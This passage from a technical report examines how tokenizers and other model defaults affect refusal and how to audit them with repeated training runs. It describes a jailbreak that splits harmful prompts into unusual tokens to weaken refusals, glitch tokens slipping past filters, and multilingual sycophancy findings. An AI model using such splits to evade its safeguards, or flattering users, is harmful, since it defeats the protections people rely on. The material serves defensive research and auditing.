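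The amount of training text may explain some of the differences in robustness, although Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that it does not. Before they retrained four models on identical text, the one with Comma's tokenizer was the most robust of the four, with a drop of 22% compared with 26% for the others. After retraining, its drop was 24%, within the others' range of 23% to 25%. Longer training may also matter more than they suggest. Alibaba's own Qwen3-8B, which had far more training, lost only 11%, compared with 26% for the small model with a Qwen-3 tokenizer, although the two also differ in size and data.

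### Which tokenizer properties predict performance

Off-the-shelf tokenizers differ in several ways at once. In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) varied the design more systematically by building 44 tokenizers with different algorithms, rules for splitting text and sample text. Nearly all had about 128,000 entries. Adding two existing tokenizers gave 46 configurations for otherwise identical models of 1.27 billion parameters.

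The aim was to find properties of a tokenizer that predict a model's performance without training the model. The best predictor was Rényi efficiency, which measures how evenly a tokenizer uses its vocabulary *V*:

efficiency = −log Σₜ *p*(*t*)² / log |*V*|,

where *p*(*t*) is the share of all tokens in a text that are token *t*. It equals 1 when every token is equally common. Its correlation with the error in predicting text in the training languages was −0.80, so more even use went with better predictions. But it did not significantly predict scores on tests of grammar or programming. The only property that predicted scores on MBPP, a set of programming tasks, was how well token boundaries matched the structure of code.

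A builder who picks a tokenizer for efficiency therefore selects for some abilities and leaves others to chance. Meister did not test refusal, so it is unknown whether any of these tokenizer properties predicts it.

### The missing refusal test

Nobody seems to have measured refusal in models that differ only in their tokenizers. The fourteen matched models are base models, with no safety training. But they are public, so a team could fine-tune all of them on the same conversations, including refusals. The team could then send each model the same harmful and harmless requests in all five languages, in clean and altered forms, and measure how much its refusal rate changes between the two forms.

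During safety training, long conversations could exceed the 4,096-token sequences on which the models trained, because the same English text takes about 3.6 times as many tokens with ByT5's tokenizer as with XGLM's. The team would also have to check comprehension, because the models scored barely above chance on multilingual reading tests. If a model doesn't understand a request in Farsi, its response won't show whether it would have refused the request had it understood.

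Chance variation between training runs would be a bigger problem. In the 150-model experiment, the difference between two single models trained by the same recipe had a standard error of 4.9 points. At that level of variation, the refusal rates of two models with different tokenizers would have to differ by about 9.6 points to be significant at the 5% level. Fourteen models make 91 pairs, and on average four or five of those would pass the threshold by chance alone.

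A smaller experiment with three pretraining runs each for TokenMonster, XGLM and Llama-3.2 would be more informative, lowering the threshold to about 5.5 points. Three Llama-3.2 runs and one of each of the others already exist, so the team would need only four more, each taking three to five days on a machine with eight GPUs.

### The same text in unusual pieces

Geh and colleagues found that splitting a harmful request into unusual tokens can weaken a model's refusals even though the text is unchanged. An ordinary user can't cause this by typing, because the tokenizer always produces the canonical split. The risk applies to models that people can download and to services that accept token numbers in place of text.

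Models can often understand such splits without having trained on them. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that base models produced incoherent text when given a prompt one character at a time, and that supervised fine-tuning brought most of the improvement. Models often learn to refuse at the same stage, but their refusals carry over to unusual splits less reliably than their comprehension does.

Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, began by measuring how much a single split matters. They gave the base model OLMo-2-7B sentences followed by a target continuation *y* and computed

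*f* = −log *p*(*y* | tokens of the sentence),

which is higher when the model finds the continuation less likely. They then replaced one token with two shorter ones that spell the same string, and recorded the change in *f*. Across twenty sentences, the vocabulary allowed 526 such splits.

The median change was 0.11 nats (units of natural logarithm), which made the continuation about 10% less likely. In 39.2% of cases, the split made it more likely. The largest change was 4.02 nats, which made it 56 times less likely. Among the splits that raised *f*, the top tenth accounted for a third of the total increase. An average over random splits would therefore be a poor estimate of the worst case.

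### How the refusal signal weakens

The next experiments used the instruction-tuned version of the model, which does refuse. Wolf and colleagues trained two probes, simple classifiers that use the model's internal state at the end of a prompt. One distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the other sorts harmful prompts into six topics. Both learned only from canonical splits. The table gives their accuracy on harmful prompts not used in training.

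| Split of the prompt | Refusal probe | Topic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random, with as many added tokens as the attack | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Chosen by an attack | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Random splits weakened both the refusal signal and the model's representation of the request's topic. The attack's splits weakened the refusal signal much further, but weakened the topic signal only about as much as random splits did.

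An intervention supports this explanation. Wolf and colleagues took 80 attacked prompts that the model had answered unsafely and shifted its internal state along the refusal direction, toward the side associated with harmful prompts. The model then refused 78.7% of the prompts. After a random shift of the same size, 92.5% of the responses were still unsafe. The model can therefore still refuse an unusually split prompt, but the prompt does not trigger refusal on its own.

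It is less certain that the signal is gone. The researchers argue that it is absent rather than moved, because a newly fitted probe did no better on the original model. But they fitted both probes to that model's canonical prompts, so the two were bound to give similar results. A probe trained on unusual splits could settle whether the signal is still there.

### Consistency training

Ordinary training uses only the canonical split of each prompt, so it leaves behavior on the others underspecified. Consistency training adds the missing constraint. Wolf and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the model as a reference and gave it each prompt in canonical form. A second copy, the student, received the same prompt in eight random splits as well as the canonical one. For each split *s*, the student's penalty was

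*D*(*s*) = Σⱼ KL( *p*(reference | canonical prompt, *y*₍<ⱼ₎) ‖ *p*(student | *s*, *y*₍<ⱼ₎) ),

where *y* is the reference's own answer, *y*₍<ⱼ₎ is the part before token *j*, and KL measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from the reference's. To save computation, the student learned only from the canonical split and the two splits with the largest penalties. The method needs no labels or human-written refusals, because the reference already refuses harmful prompts in canonical form. A variant compares the two models' internal states at the end of the prompt instead of their outputs.

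Only the prompt is split in unusual ways, and the answer stays canonical. Wolf and colleagues prove that this leaves the training optimum unchanged. Let *Z* be the text of the prompt, *S* its split and *X* the answer. The lowest possible loss is the uncertainty about the answer given everything the model receives. Because the split is chosen at random from the valid splits of *Z*, it carries no information about the answer beyond what *Z* carries:

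*H*(*X* | *Z*, *S*) = *H*(*X* | *Z*).

A perfect model would therefore give the same probabilities for every split and reach the same minimum loss as before.

Splitting the answer at random would raise the minimum loss, because the model would also have to predict how each answer was split. If an answer had four equally likely splits, even a perfect model's loss would rise by log 4, or about 1.39 nats. In models trained with heavy splitting of both prompts and answers, 42% to 92% of output tokens were non-canonical, compared with less than 0.1% when only the prompts were split.

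### Results and costs

The table gives results for OLMo-2-7B. Attack success is based on 200 harmful requests and a new search for weaknesses in each model. Over-refusal is based on harmless prompts that sound alarming. The last three columns give percentage-point changes on MMLU (knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (following instructions).

| Training | Attack success | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
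|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% | – | – | – |
| Own answers, canonical splits only | 32.5% | 10.2% | −2.0 | −4.2 | −6.7 |
| Own answers, unusual splits | 3.0% | 8.5% | −0.6 | −6.4 | −5.9 |
| Consistency of output probabilities | 2.0% | 6.8% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| Consistency of internal states | 3.8% | 6.4% | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, unusual splits | 2.0% | 23.5% | −5.8 | −12.8 | −18.5 |

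The second and third rows come from a simpler version of the method, in which the student learns to reproduce the reference's answers word for word. They differ only in whether the prompts had unusual splits. Attack success was far lower with the unusual splits, but benchmark scores fell by similar amounts overall. Most of the drop in scores on this model therefore seems to come from further fine-tuning of any kind, as one would expect if unusual splits leave the optimum unchanged.

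Smaller models lost more performance on general benchmarks. Consistency of output probabilities lowered attack success from 32.0% to 0.5% on Llama-3.2-3B and from 38.5% to 9.5% on Gemma-3-4B, but both models lost more than 20 points on IFEval, and Gemma also lost 10 points on MMLU. The cause of these losses is unclear because no control with canonical splits was reported for these models.

Harmful prompts were essential to the training. When it used only harmless prompts, attack success fell from 40.0% to 31.5%, about the same as with no unusual splits. The model had learned to process unusual splits, since the distance between its internal states for unusual and canonical splits of harmful prompts had fallen by about three quarters. Yet the refusal probe classified only 33.3% of attacked prompts as harmful, compared with 92.1% when the training included harmful prompts. When the training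 used only harmful prompts, the model refused 46.5% of ordinary instructions.

Consistency training also made models more robust to spelling errors, although the training included no misspellings. Eight random character changes raised the original model's rate of unsafe responses from zero to 19.5%, while both consistency-trained models stayed at or below 1%. The model trained on harmless prompts alone reached 26.5%.

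The benefit did not always extend to attacks that add text to the request. Making output probabilities consistent raised the success rate of one such attack from 65.5% to 81.6% on OLMo and from 46.5% to 73.5% on Gemma. Making internal states consistent lowered it on all three models. A builder who tested only unusual token splits would have found the two methods about equally good and might have chosen the one that made the other attack easier.

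The absolute rates depend on the judge. Wolf and colleagues used Llama Guard, and a second judge gave lower rates throughout, such as 13.0% instead of 32.5% for training on canonical splits. Under both judges, consistency training made the model much safer against unusual splits.

### Languages that need more tokens

Canonical tokenization can also split words into many small pieces in some languages. TokenMonster's tokenizer uses 1.75 tokens for an average English word but 7.74 for a Farsi one. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, cites a finding that safety training reduced harmful output by about 45% in languages with abundant training text but only 20% in those with little, and partly attributes the gap to tokenization.

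The most direct evidence for a link comes from *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models in 38 languages for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the facts. Rates were 11 to 36 points higher in languages nearly absent from instruction tuning than in well-resourced ones. The paper identifies the number of tokens per word as a structural driver of the problem.

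But languages that need many tokens per word usually also have little training data, so a correlation across languages can't separate the effects of the two. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, an Indian model, showed almost no gap between well-resourced and lower-resourced languages. Shah and colleagues credit both models' training data and also Sarvam-M's specialized tokenizer.

Because of how responses are scored, a tokenizer could also change the measured rate of sycophancy without changing which response the model assigns a higher probability. Shah and colleagues gave each model two prepared responses, one agreeing and one disagreeing, and counted the one with the higher average log-probability per token as its preference. Suppose that both responses are 40 bytes long, and that the agreeing one has a total log-probability of −24 over 16 tokens and the disagreeing one has −20 over 10 tokens. The model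 assigns a higher probability to the disagreeing response, but the averages are −1.5 and −2.0, so the agreeing response scores higher. Dividing by bytes, as Altıntaş and colleagues did, gives −0.6 and −0.5, so the disagreeing response scores higher.

The evidence against a tokenizer effect on safety is weak. *IndicSafe* ran 5,000 prompts in 12 languages through two multilingual tokenizers, found no unknown tokens, and concluded that script coverage does not explain the differences in safety. However, the two tokenizers belong to IndicBERT and XLM-R, not to the Mistral, Qwen and LLaMA models whose refusals it reports. A tokenizer can also cover a script completely and still split every word into fragments.

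Across the fourteen matched models, tokens per word did not significantly predict robustness. TokenMonster had the smallest average drop in accuracy even though it split Farsi most finely. These tests measured accuracy on altered questions, though, and refusal may behave differently.

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili retained less than 10% of the English refusal signal in most combinations of language and model. The models seemed to represent the concepts without connecting them to refusal, much as OLMo did with unusual splits. But translation changes the words as well as the tokens, so the resemblance doesn't show that the tokenizer is responsible. A better test would be to pretrain two models on the same Farsi text, one with TokenMonster's tokenizer and one with XGLM's, and give both the same safety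 training.

### Rarely trained tokens

The text used to build a tokenizer can contain strings that hardly appear in the model's training data. The vocabulary then includes tokens whose vectors are rarely updated during training. *GlitchMiner* (2024) describes the extreme cases, called glitch tokens, which can cause nonsensical output and can sometimes get past content filters. Reusing another model's tokenizer makes such tokens more likely, since its vocabulary was not fitted to the new model's training data.

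Efforts to treat languages more equally could have a similar side effect. One of Meister's tokenizers used nearly the same number of tokens for equivalent sentences in different languages, but its model was among the worst at predicting text when compared with models that had similar tokenizers. Meister suggests, but did not test, that such tokenizers devote more of their vocabulary to languages that were rare in the training data, so the tokens for those languages received few updates.

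Safety training uses far less text than pretraining, so a model can learn what a token means without ever seeing it in an example of a refusal. Whether this weakens refusal is an open question. A tester could compare refusal rates for harmful requests that contain such tokens and for paraphrases that avoid them, after checking that the model understands both.

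## How to audit a default and act on the result

There is little published evidence on individual settings, so a builder who wants to know whether a default affects refusal usually has to test it. The builder first lists the settings and decides which ones are worth the cost of testing. The builder then trains models with the alternatives and checks whether refusal changes more than it does between runs with the same settings.

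### Find the defaults and rank them

The list should contain the values the model actually ran with, which a configuration file may not show. When the file omits a setting, the code supplies a default, as it does for LLaVA's encoder layer. The safest method is to have the program print every setting after loading, once in training and once in service, and compare the two printouts. Any difference is an inference-time change that possibly nobody chose.

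Service providers add their own settings. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that two providers may offer the same model with different context lengths or levels of weight compression, which can materially change its capabilities. It advises evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings.

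Next to each value, the auditor records why someone chose it. Papers and code histories sometimes give a reason, and the engineer who made the choice may remember one. For a model like LLaVA, the result could look like this.

| Default | Recorded reason | What a controlled test requires | How it could affect refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last encoder layer | 0.96 points on ScienceQA | Retraining from the projector onward | Safety training covers only this layer's features |
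| Two-layer MLP projector | Small gains on GQA and MM-Vet | Retraining from the projector onward | It determines where image vectors fall relative to text |
| Maximum number of tiles | More detail at an acceptable cost | Retraining, or an inference-time change if training included small grids | It limits which written requests the model can read |
| Blank bars around images | They keep the whole picture | Retraining, or an inference-time change if operators may switch it | Blank areas can shift the refusal rate |
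| Tokenizer | It came with the language model | New pretraining | Safety training covers mostly canonical splits |

None of these reasons concerns safety, so the table can't show which default is the most dangerous. The auditor has to rank the defaults by judgment, weighing each one's plausible effect on refusal against the resources needed to test it. Padding belongs near the top because a first test takes only a few hours. The tokenizer takes the most resources to test, but it is also the hardest to replace later, so a builder who intends to audit it should do so before the main pretraining run.

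### Fix the rules before seeing results

Before training any variants, the builder writes down separate equivalence margins for benchmarks and refusal, the stress tests, the judge and the number of runs. D'Amour and colleagues call for explicitly testing every required behavior that ordinary held-out data do not guarantee, so each stress test should correspond to a stated requirement. The plan also needs harmless requests and human labels for a sample of each variant's responses.

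The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends preregistration, in which evaluators agree on the experiments and a draft of the report before testing. It also recommends adjusting prompts and settings on one set of questions and reporting results on another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustment. That ratio suits capability tests, where evaluators may try many prompts to get the best performance. An audit of refusal needs less adjustment, so evaluators can keep most of the requests for the final test.

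The plan should also state what happens if a check fails. Chang and colleagues did this before they repeated pretraining with 1 billion parameters. They predicted that a smaller trial run would stay within 1% of the original's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on each of eleven datasets. If it didn't, they would stop and investigate. The largest difference was 4.7%. They then trained a second copy from the same seed, found that the two copies differed by a similar amount, and went ahead. Because they had written the rule down, readers can see that the check failed and that the explanation came afterward.

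### A worked example with two tokenizers

Suppose tokenizers A and B give equivalent benchmark results. A builder pretrains a 1-billion-parameter model with each, gives both models the same safety training, and finds that the model using A answers 24% of harmful requests and the model using B answers 29%.

The builder first has to make the two models comparable. Altıntaş and colleagues matched the number of training tokens instead of the amount of text, because the same text would have given some models many more training steps, and training length strongly affects performance. If A and B need about the same number of tokens for a given text, the choice between matching tokens and matching text hardly matters. Otherwise, the builder should train at least one extra model on matched text.

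The next question is whether chance could explain the 5-point gap. If rates vary as much as in the 150-model experiment, where one model's rate had a standard error of 3.44 points, the difference with *n* pretraining runs per tokenizer has a standard error of

SE = √2 × 3.44 / √*n*.

The computing time in the table covers both tokenizers. It is based on Chang and colleagues' figures of about 745 hours on an H200 chip for each pretraining run, 30 for safety training, and 2 for generating and judging responses.

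| Runs per tokenizer | SE of the difference | *p*-value of a 5-point gap | Chance of detecting a true 5-point gap | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 0.30 | 18% | 1,600 |
| 3 | 2.8 points | 0.08 | 43% | 4,700 |
| 4 | 2.4 points | 0.04 | 54% | 6,200 |
| 8 | 1.7 points | 0.004 | 83% | 12,400 |

With one run each, two equally safe tokenizers would produce a gap of at least 5 points 30% of the time. With four runs each, an observed gap of 5 points would be significant at the 5% level, but the observed gap may be smaller than the true one. If the true difference is 5 points, four runs each will produce a significant result only 54% of the time. Eight runs each raise that chance above 80%, the usual target.

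These numbers treat the standard error as known. If the builder estimates it from the audit's own runs, the test has to allow for error in that estimate, and the builder needs about six runs per tokenizer for significance and about nine for 80% power. The builder should still estimate it, because the judge's errors mean the true standard error could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 5.7 points, and the number of runs needed for significance ranges from one to ten per tokenizer as a result.

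Repeating the safety training is a cheaper way to gain some precision. If the builder repeats it four times on each pretrained model, only the 2.1 points of variation from safety training shrink, and the standard error per pretraining run falls to

√(2.7² + 2.1²/4) ≈ 2.9 points.

Three pretraining runs per tokenizer are then enough for significance, and six for 80% power. The total cost falls by about 16%.

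An equivalence test with a 3-point margin for refusal would need at least eight runs per tokenizer to pass, even if the tokenizers' averages were identical. Over-refusal varies more between runs, so a 5-point gap in that measure would need seven runs per tokenizer to be significant.

A mixed model can combine these sources of variation in one analysis:

logit P(run *r* answers request *i*) = *a* + *b* × design + *uᵣ* + *vᵢ*.

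Here *b* is the effect of the design, *uᵣ* is the run's departure from the average for its design, and *vᵢ* reflects how readily models answer that request. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* announces a report in which NIST applied statistical models of this kind to 22 language models on three benchmarks, to estimate the difficulty of each question and the sources of variation. Those language models were finished, so an audit has to add the term for training runs, *uᵣ*. If the builder leaves it out, the analysis will treat thousands of responses from one run as independent evidence about the design.

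### Projectors need their own noise estimate

The 3.44-point figure does not apply to two projectors attached to the same language model, because both variants share one pretraining run. The 2.1-point figure for later training cannot replace it, because it reflects only the order of text examples, whereas each projector starts from random weights and then goes through caption training and visual instruction tuning.

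Two designs can also differ in how much their results vary. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) trained robot-control models with four vision encoders, using three seeds for each. The standard deviation of the success rate was 0.18 points with one encoder and 1.74 with another. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, but a builder who measured it for the steadier encoder and assumed the same for the other could have been badly overconfident. An audit should therefore estimate a standard deviation *s* for each variant and combine them:

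SE = √( *s*²(A)/*n*(A) + *s*²(B)/*n*(B) ).

The builder also has to check what the seed controls. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports results for 7-billion-parameter vision-language models trained on LLaVA's data with three seeds. The seeds changed the starting weights but not the order of the examples, so the reported spread of 0.1 to 1.1 points is a lower bound on the variation between training runs.

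Small gaps between projector variants are easy to overinterpret. In *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* (2026), a model that answers questions about musical performances scored 97.3% with its question projector frozen and 95.5% with it tuned. The paper warns against ranking the two, because the gap is within the variation between seeds. Close averages can also hide a real difference. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) found two image-recognition variants only 0.03 points apart over three seeds, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.8 to 1.7 points. With only three pairs of runs, the interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors in each direction, instead of the usual 1.96.

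A result with one language model may not hold for another, so a builder who wants to recommend a projector to others should repeat the comparison on at least one more model.

### When averages match but failures differ

Suppose an audit with four runs per design finds that both designs answer 26% of 1,000 harmful requests. In the hypothetical results below, we count a request as answered by a design if more than half of that design's runs answer it.

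| | B answers | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A answers** | 180 | 80 |
| **A refuses** | 80 | 660 |

The designs have the same attack success rate, but their results differ on 160 requests. Any two groups of runs would differ on some requests, even if all the runs came from one design. To find out how many, the builder can divide the same eight runs into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways. If the groups differ on only 70 to 130 requests in the other 34 divisions, the division by design has the most differences, and its *p*-value is 1/35, or about 0.03. With three runs per design there are only ten divisions, so the *p*-value can't fall below 0.1 however different the designs are.

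The report on such an audit should give the shared average, the 160 disagreements and the range for the other divisions, then describe the requests on which the designs differ. If A's additional failures involve copyright and B's involve weapons, the designs are not equally safe in any useful sense. Chang and colleagues' release shows one way to publish these details responsibly. It includes the judge's labels for each prompt but identifies prompts by number and source and omits the models' responses.

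An average can also hide occasional bad runs. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained a detector of false answers 59 times with different seeds. Most runs scored about 0.97, but 12 fell below the required 0.70, several of them to near chance. The mean was 0.884, a score almost none of the runs had. Of 27 training recipes whose mean met the required score, 15 fell below it in more than one run in ten.

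Choi and colleagues propose fixing the bar, the tolerated failure rate ε and the number of runs in advance, then counting every run, including those a developer would normally discard. To show with error level δ that no more than a share ε of runs fail, a recipe without any failures needs

*N* ≥ log δ / log(1 − ε)

runs. That comes to 22 runs if both values are 10%, 59 if they are 5% and 459 if they are 1%. In an audit of refusal, the bar might be an attack success rate of 35%. Eight runs that all stay below it would still be compatible with a quarter of future runs exceeding it, at 90% confidence. Twenty-two runs of LLaVA's projector recipe would take about two weeks on one eight-processor machine, at the speed of the earlier retraining study. Twenty-two pretraining runs with one tokenizer would take about 17,000 chip-hours, so few builders could make this claim about a tokenizer.

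### Test settings together

The effect of one setting may depend on another. In the study that reduced the gap between image and text vectors, the new training penalty lowered LLaVA's unsafe rate by 5.6 points and a sturdier encoder by about 6.4. If the effects were additive, the two together would have lowered it by 12 points, but they lowered it by about 17. The extra 5 points may be an interaction or chance. The study reported no spread over repeated runs, so we can't tell which.

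To find out, a builder trains all four combinations of two settings. The interaction is

(rate with both changes − rate with only the first) − (rate with only the second − rate with neither).

If each combination has *n* runs with standard deviation *s*, the standard error is *s*/√*n* for the average effect of one setting and 2*s*/√*n* for the interaction. An interaction therefore takes four times as many runs to detect as an average effect of the same size. With four runs per combination and a standard deviation of 2.1 points, an average effect would have to reach about 2.1 points to be significant, and an interaction about 4.1.

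Most builders can't test every pair of settings, so it makes sense to start with settings that act on the same information, such as the encoder layer and the projector, or the tile limit and the filter's image size. A tokenizer is a poor candidate for a large grid because each new combination needs another pretraining run.

### Cheaper tests and what they miss

**Changing a finished model** takes hours, while retraining takes weeks, so it is a good way to decide which defaults to audit. A large effect shows that this model's refusals depend on the setting, but part of the effect may come from using a setting the model wasn't trained with. A small effect doesn't rule out a problem, because a model retrained with the new setting could have a weakness that the finished model lacks. The method doesn't work for a new projector or tokenizer, which a finished language model can't use without further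 training.

Retraining only the projector avoids most of that mismatch with a fraction of the compute needed for full retraining. Because the language model stays fixed, the test doesn't capture any change that visual instruction tuning would make to its refusals, or anything that safety training with the new projector would have repaired.

Shorter training runs can be enough to compare designs if the designs' ranking stays the same as training continues. *HEED* (2026) compared two ways of training a smaller vision-language model to imitate a larger one. With a quarter of the training data and three seeds, the better method led by 4.8 points on a test of reading text in images, close to its 4.7-point lead in the full-length run. This is weak evidence about refusal, which can change at the last stage of training. The study used the same seeds for both methods, but this pairing seems not to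 have improved precision, because the standard errors are about what independent runs would give.

Small models make repeated pretraining affordable. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the variation between pretraining runs was already present in models with 150 million parameters. But a small model may fail to answer a harmful request because it can't understand the request, and a design's effect on refusal may appear only in models that can understand it.

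Auditing public variants takes the least compute. Chang and colleagues spent about 5,000 chip-hours on their main set of models because others had already published the 75 pretrained models. Repeating that pretraining would have taken roughly 56,000 more. Using the fourteen models with different tokenizers and the five with different tiling schemes saves compute in the same way, although most of these designs have only one training run.

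### Whether the money is better spent elsewhere

Eight runs with each tokenizer would take about 12,400 chip-hours. The same compute would cover about 390 rounds of safety training and testing on an existing 1-billion-parameter model. Better safety data can also have a much larger effect than 5 points, as it did when LLaVA-style training included safety examples with images. Red-teaming finds specific failures that a developer can fix before release. For a developer whose model has had no safety training with images, the objection is right, and data should come first.

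Good safety training could make an audit unnecessary. If it brings the rate of unsafe behavior in both designs down to 1%, they can no longer differ by 5 points. An audit should therefore give both designs the safety training that the product will have, then test for any remaining difference.

An audit is most worthwhile when many later models will inherit the setting. Developers who copy a tokenizer or a projector design will use their own safety data, and some will use very little. A red team's findings may not carry over well, since the best attack on one model is often no longer the best after the next pretraining run. An effect measured over several runs of each design is more likely to hold for the next run. For a tokenizer, developers also have to decide before pretraining.

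The inventory and the inference-time tests need so few resources that they take hardly any away from safety data. Full retraining makes sense for organizations that publish widely copied models, and for builders who are about to change the setting and would have to train a new model anyway.

### Choose a response

A builder who has not settled on a design can use stress tests to choose among designs with equivalent benchmark results, but picking the best result tends to overstate the chosen design's safety. If two equally safe designs each have three runs, the one that looks better will appear about 1.1 points safer than it is. With five designs, the bias is about 2.3 points. The builder should therefore confirm the choice with new runs and new requests.

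The builder can also pick the safest of several finished runs. With a standard deviation of 3.44 points across runs, the safest of eight should answer harmful requests about 4.9 points less often than the average for its design. That is nearly as large as the gain from switching tokenizers in the example. However, the advantage applies only to that model and disappears when someone retrains it, and it may not extend to other stress tests.

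Training across settings is the best response when the setting will vary in use or the builder can't control it. Layer-wise training does this for encoder layers, and consistency training does it for token splits. Both have to cover the right variations. Consistency training also lowered benchmark scores and sometimes made a different attack more successful. The extra training is unnecessary for a setting that never changes in use.

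If one operator runs the model, locking the tested settings is simpler. The operator can fix the padding, the tile limit and the number of encoder layers, and prevent the service from starting if any value differs. A text service can also accept only text, so users can't supply their own token splits. None of this protects a model whose weights anyone can download, because each new operator can change the settings.

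Locked settings still need retesting after other changes. Choi and colleagues took a recipe that had no failures in 59 runs and applied it to dialogue data, where it failed by the same standard in 20 of 29 runs. A new version of the serving software can also change behavior if it compresses the weights or formats conversations differently. A small set of matched requests, sampled repeatedly, can catch large changes quickly. If the developer retrains the model, the earlier test results apply to a different training run, and only conclusions about the design carry over.

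For a hosted service, the approach that takes the least work is usually to choose a design by stress test, lock its settings and retest after updates. A developer who publishes weights has more reason to train the model across settings, since that protection stays with the model unless later fine-tuning removes it. In both cases, the developer should document the tested values and which alternatives did worse, so that the next team doesn't adopt a worse one by accident.

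### What developers disclose

Public documentation rarely gives outsiders enough information to audit a default. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies and gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes its components and architecture. Developers with downloadable models scored higher as a group. Downloading a model usually reveals its settings, but not the reasons for them or the results of alternatives.

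Model cards, the documents that accompany published models, rarely mention repeated training. In October 2026, Choi and colleagues examined the cards of 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face. In their random sample, 65% of cards listed training settings and 56% gave a fixed seed, usually 42, the default in a common training program. Only three cards in the whole survey reported results from more than one training run, and none reported how often runs fail. Two mentioned that the released model was the best of three trained with different seeds.

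Test settings are often missing too. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, a basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the temperature or the maximum response length. Where a developer and an outside group had both tested a model on the same benchmark, the developers' records contained none of these details, and the outside groups' records contained 16.6% of them. No record linked to a preregistered plan. The paper's minimum standard doesn't include seeds or hardware, so even a result that met it could rest on a single training run.

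Evaluation guidance has improved, but mainly for tests of finished models. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft guidance for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results. The international guide, published in July, recommends several trials per question, enough questions for adequate statistical power, and human checks of automatic judges. It does not cover repeated training, which outside evaluators could seldom do. It also excludes red-teaming, refusal tests and other measures of how a model tends to behave, so anyone auditing refusals has to adapt its advice.

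European law comes closer to requiring a record of defaults. The AI Act's *Annex XI* requires providers of general-purpose models to document the architecture and key design choices, including their rationale and assumptions. Providers of models that pose systemic risks must also document their evaluation results and, where applicable, their adversarial testing. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Annex 4* also requires documentation of trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements. But providers of general-purpose models give their documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so the public may never see it. Annex XI also doesn't specifically require providers to test how a design choice affects refusal or to train more than one model, so a provider could justify an encoder layer by citing a 0.96-point gain on ScienceQA.
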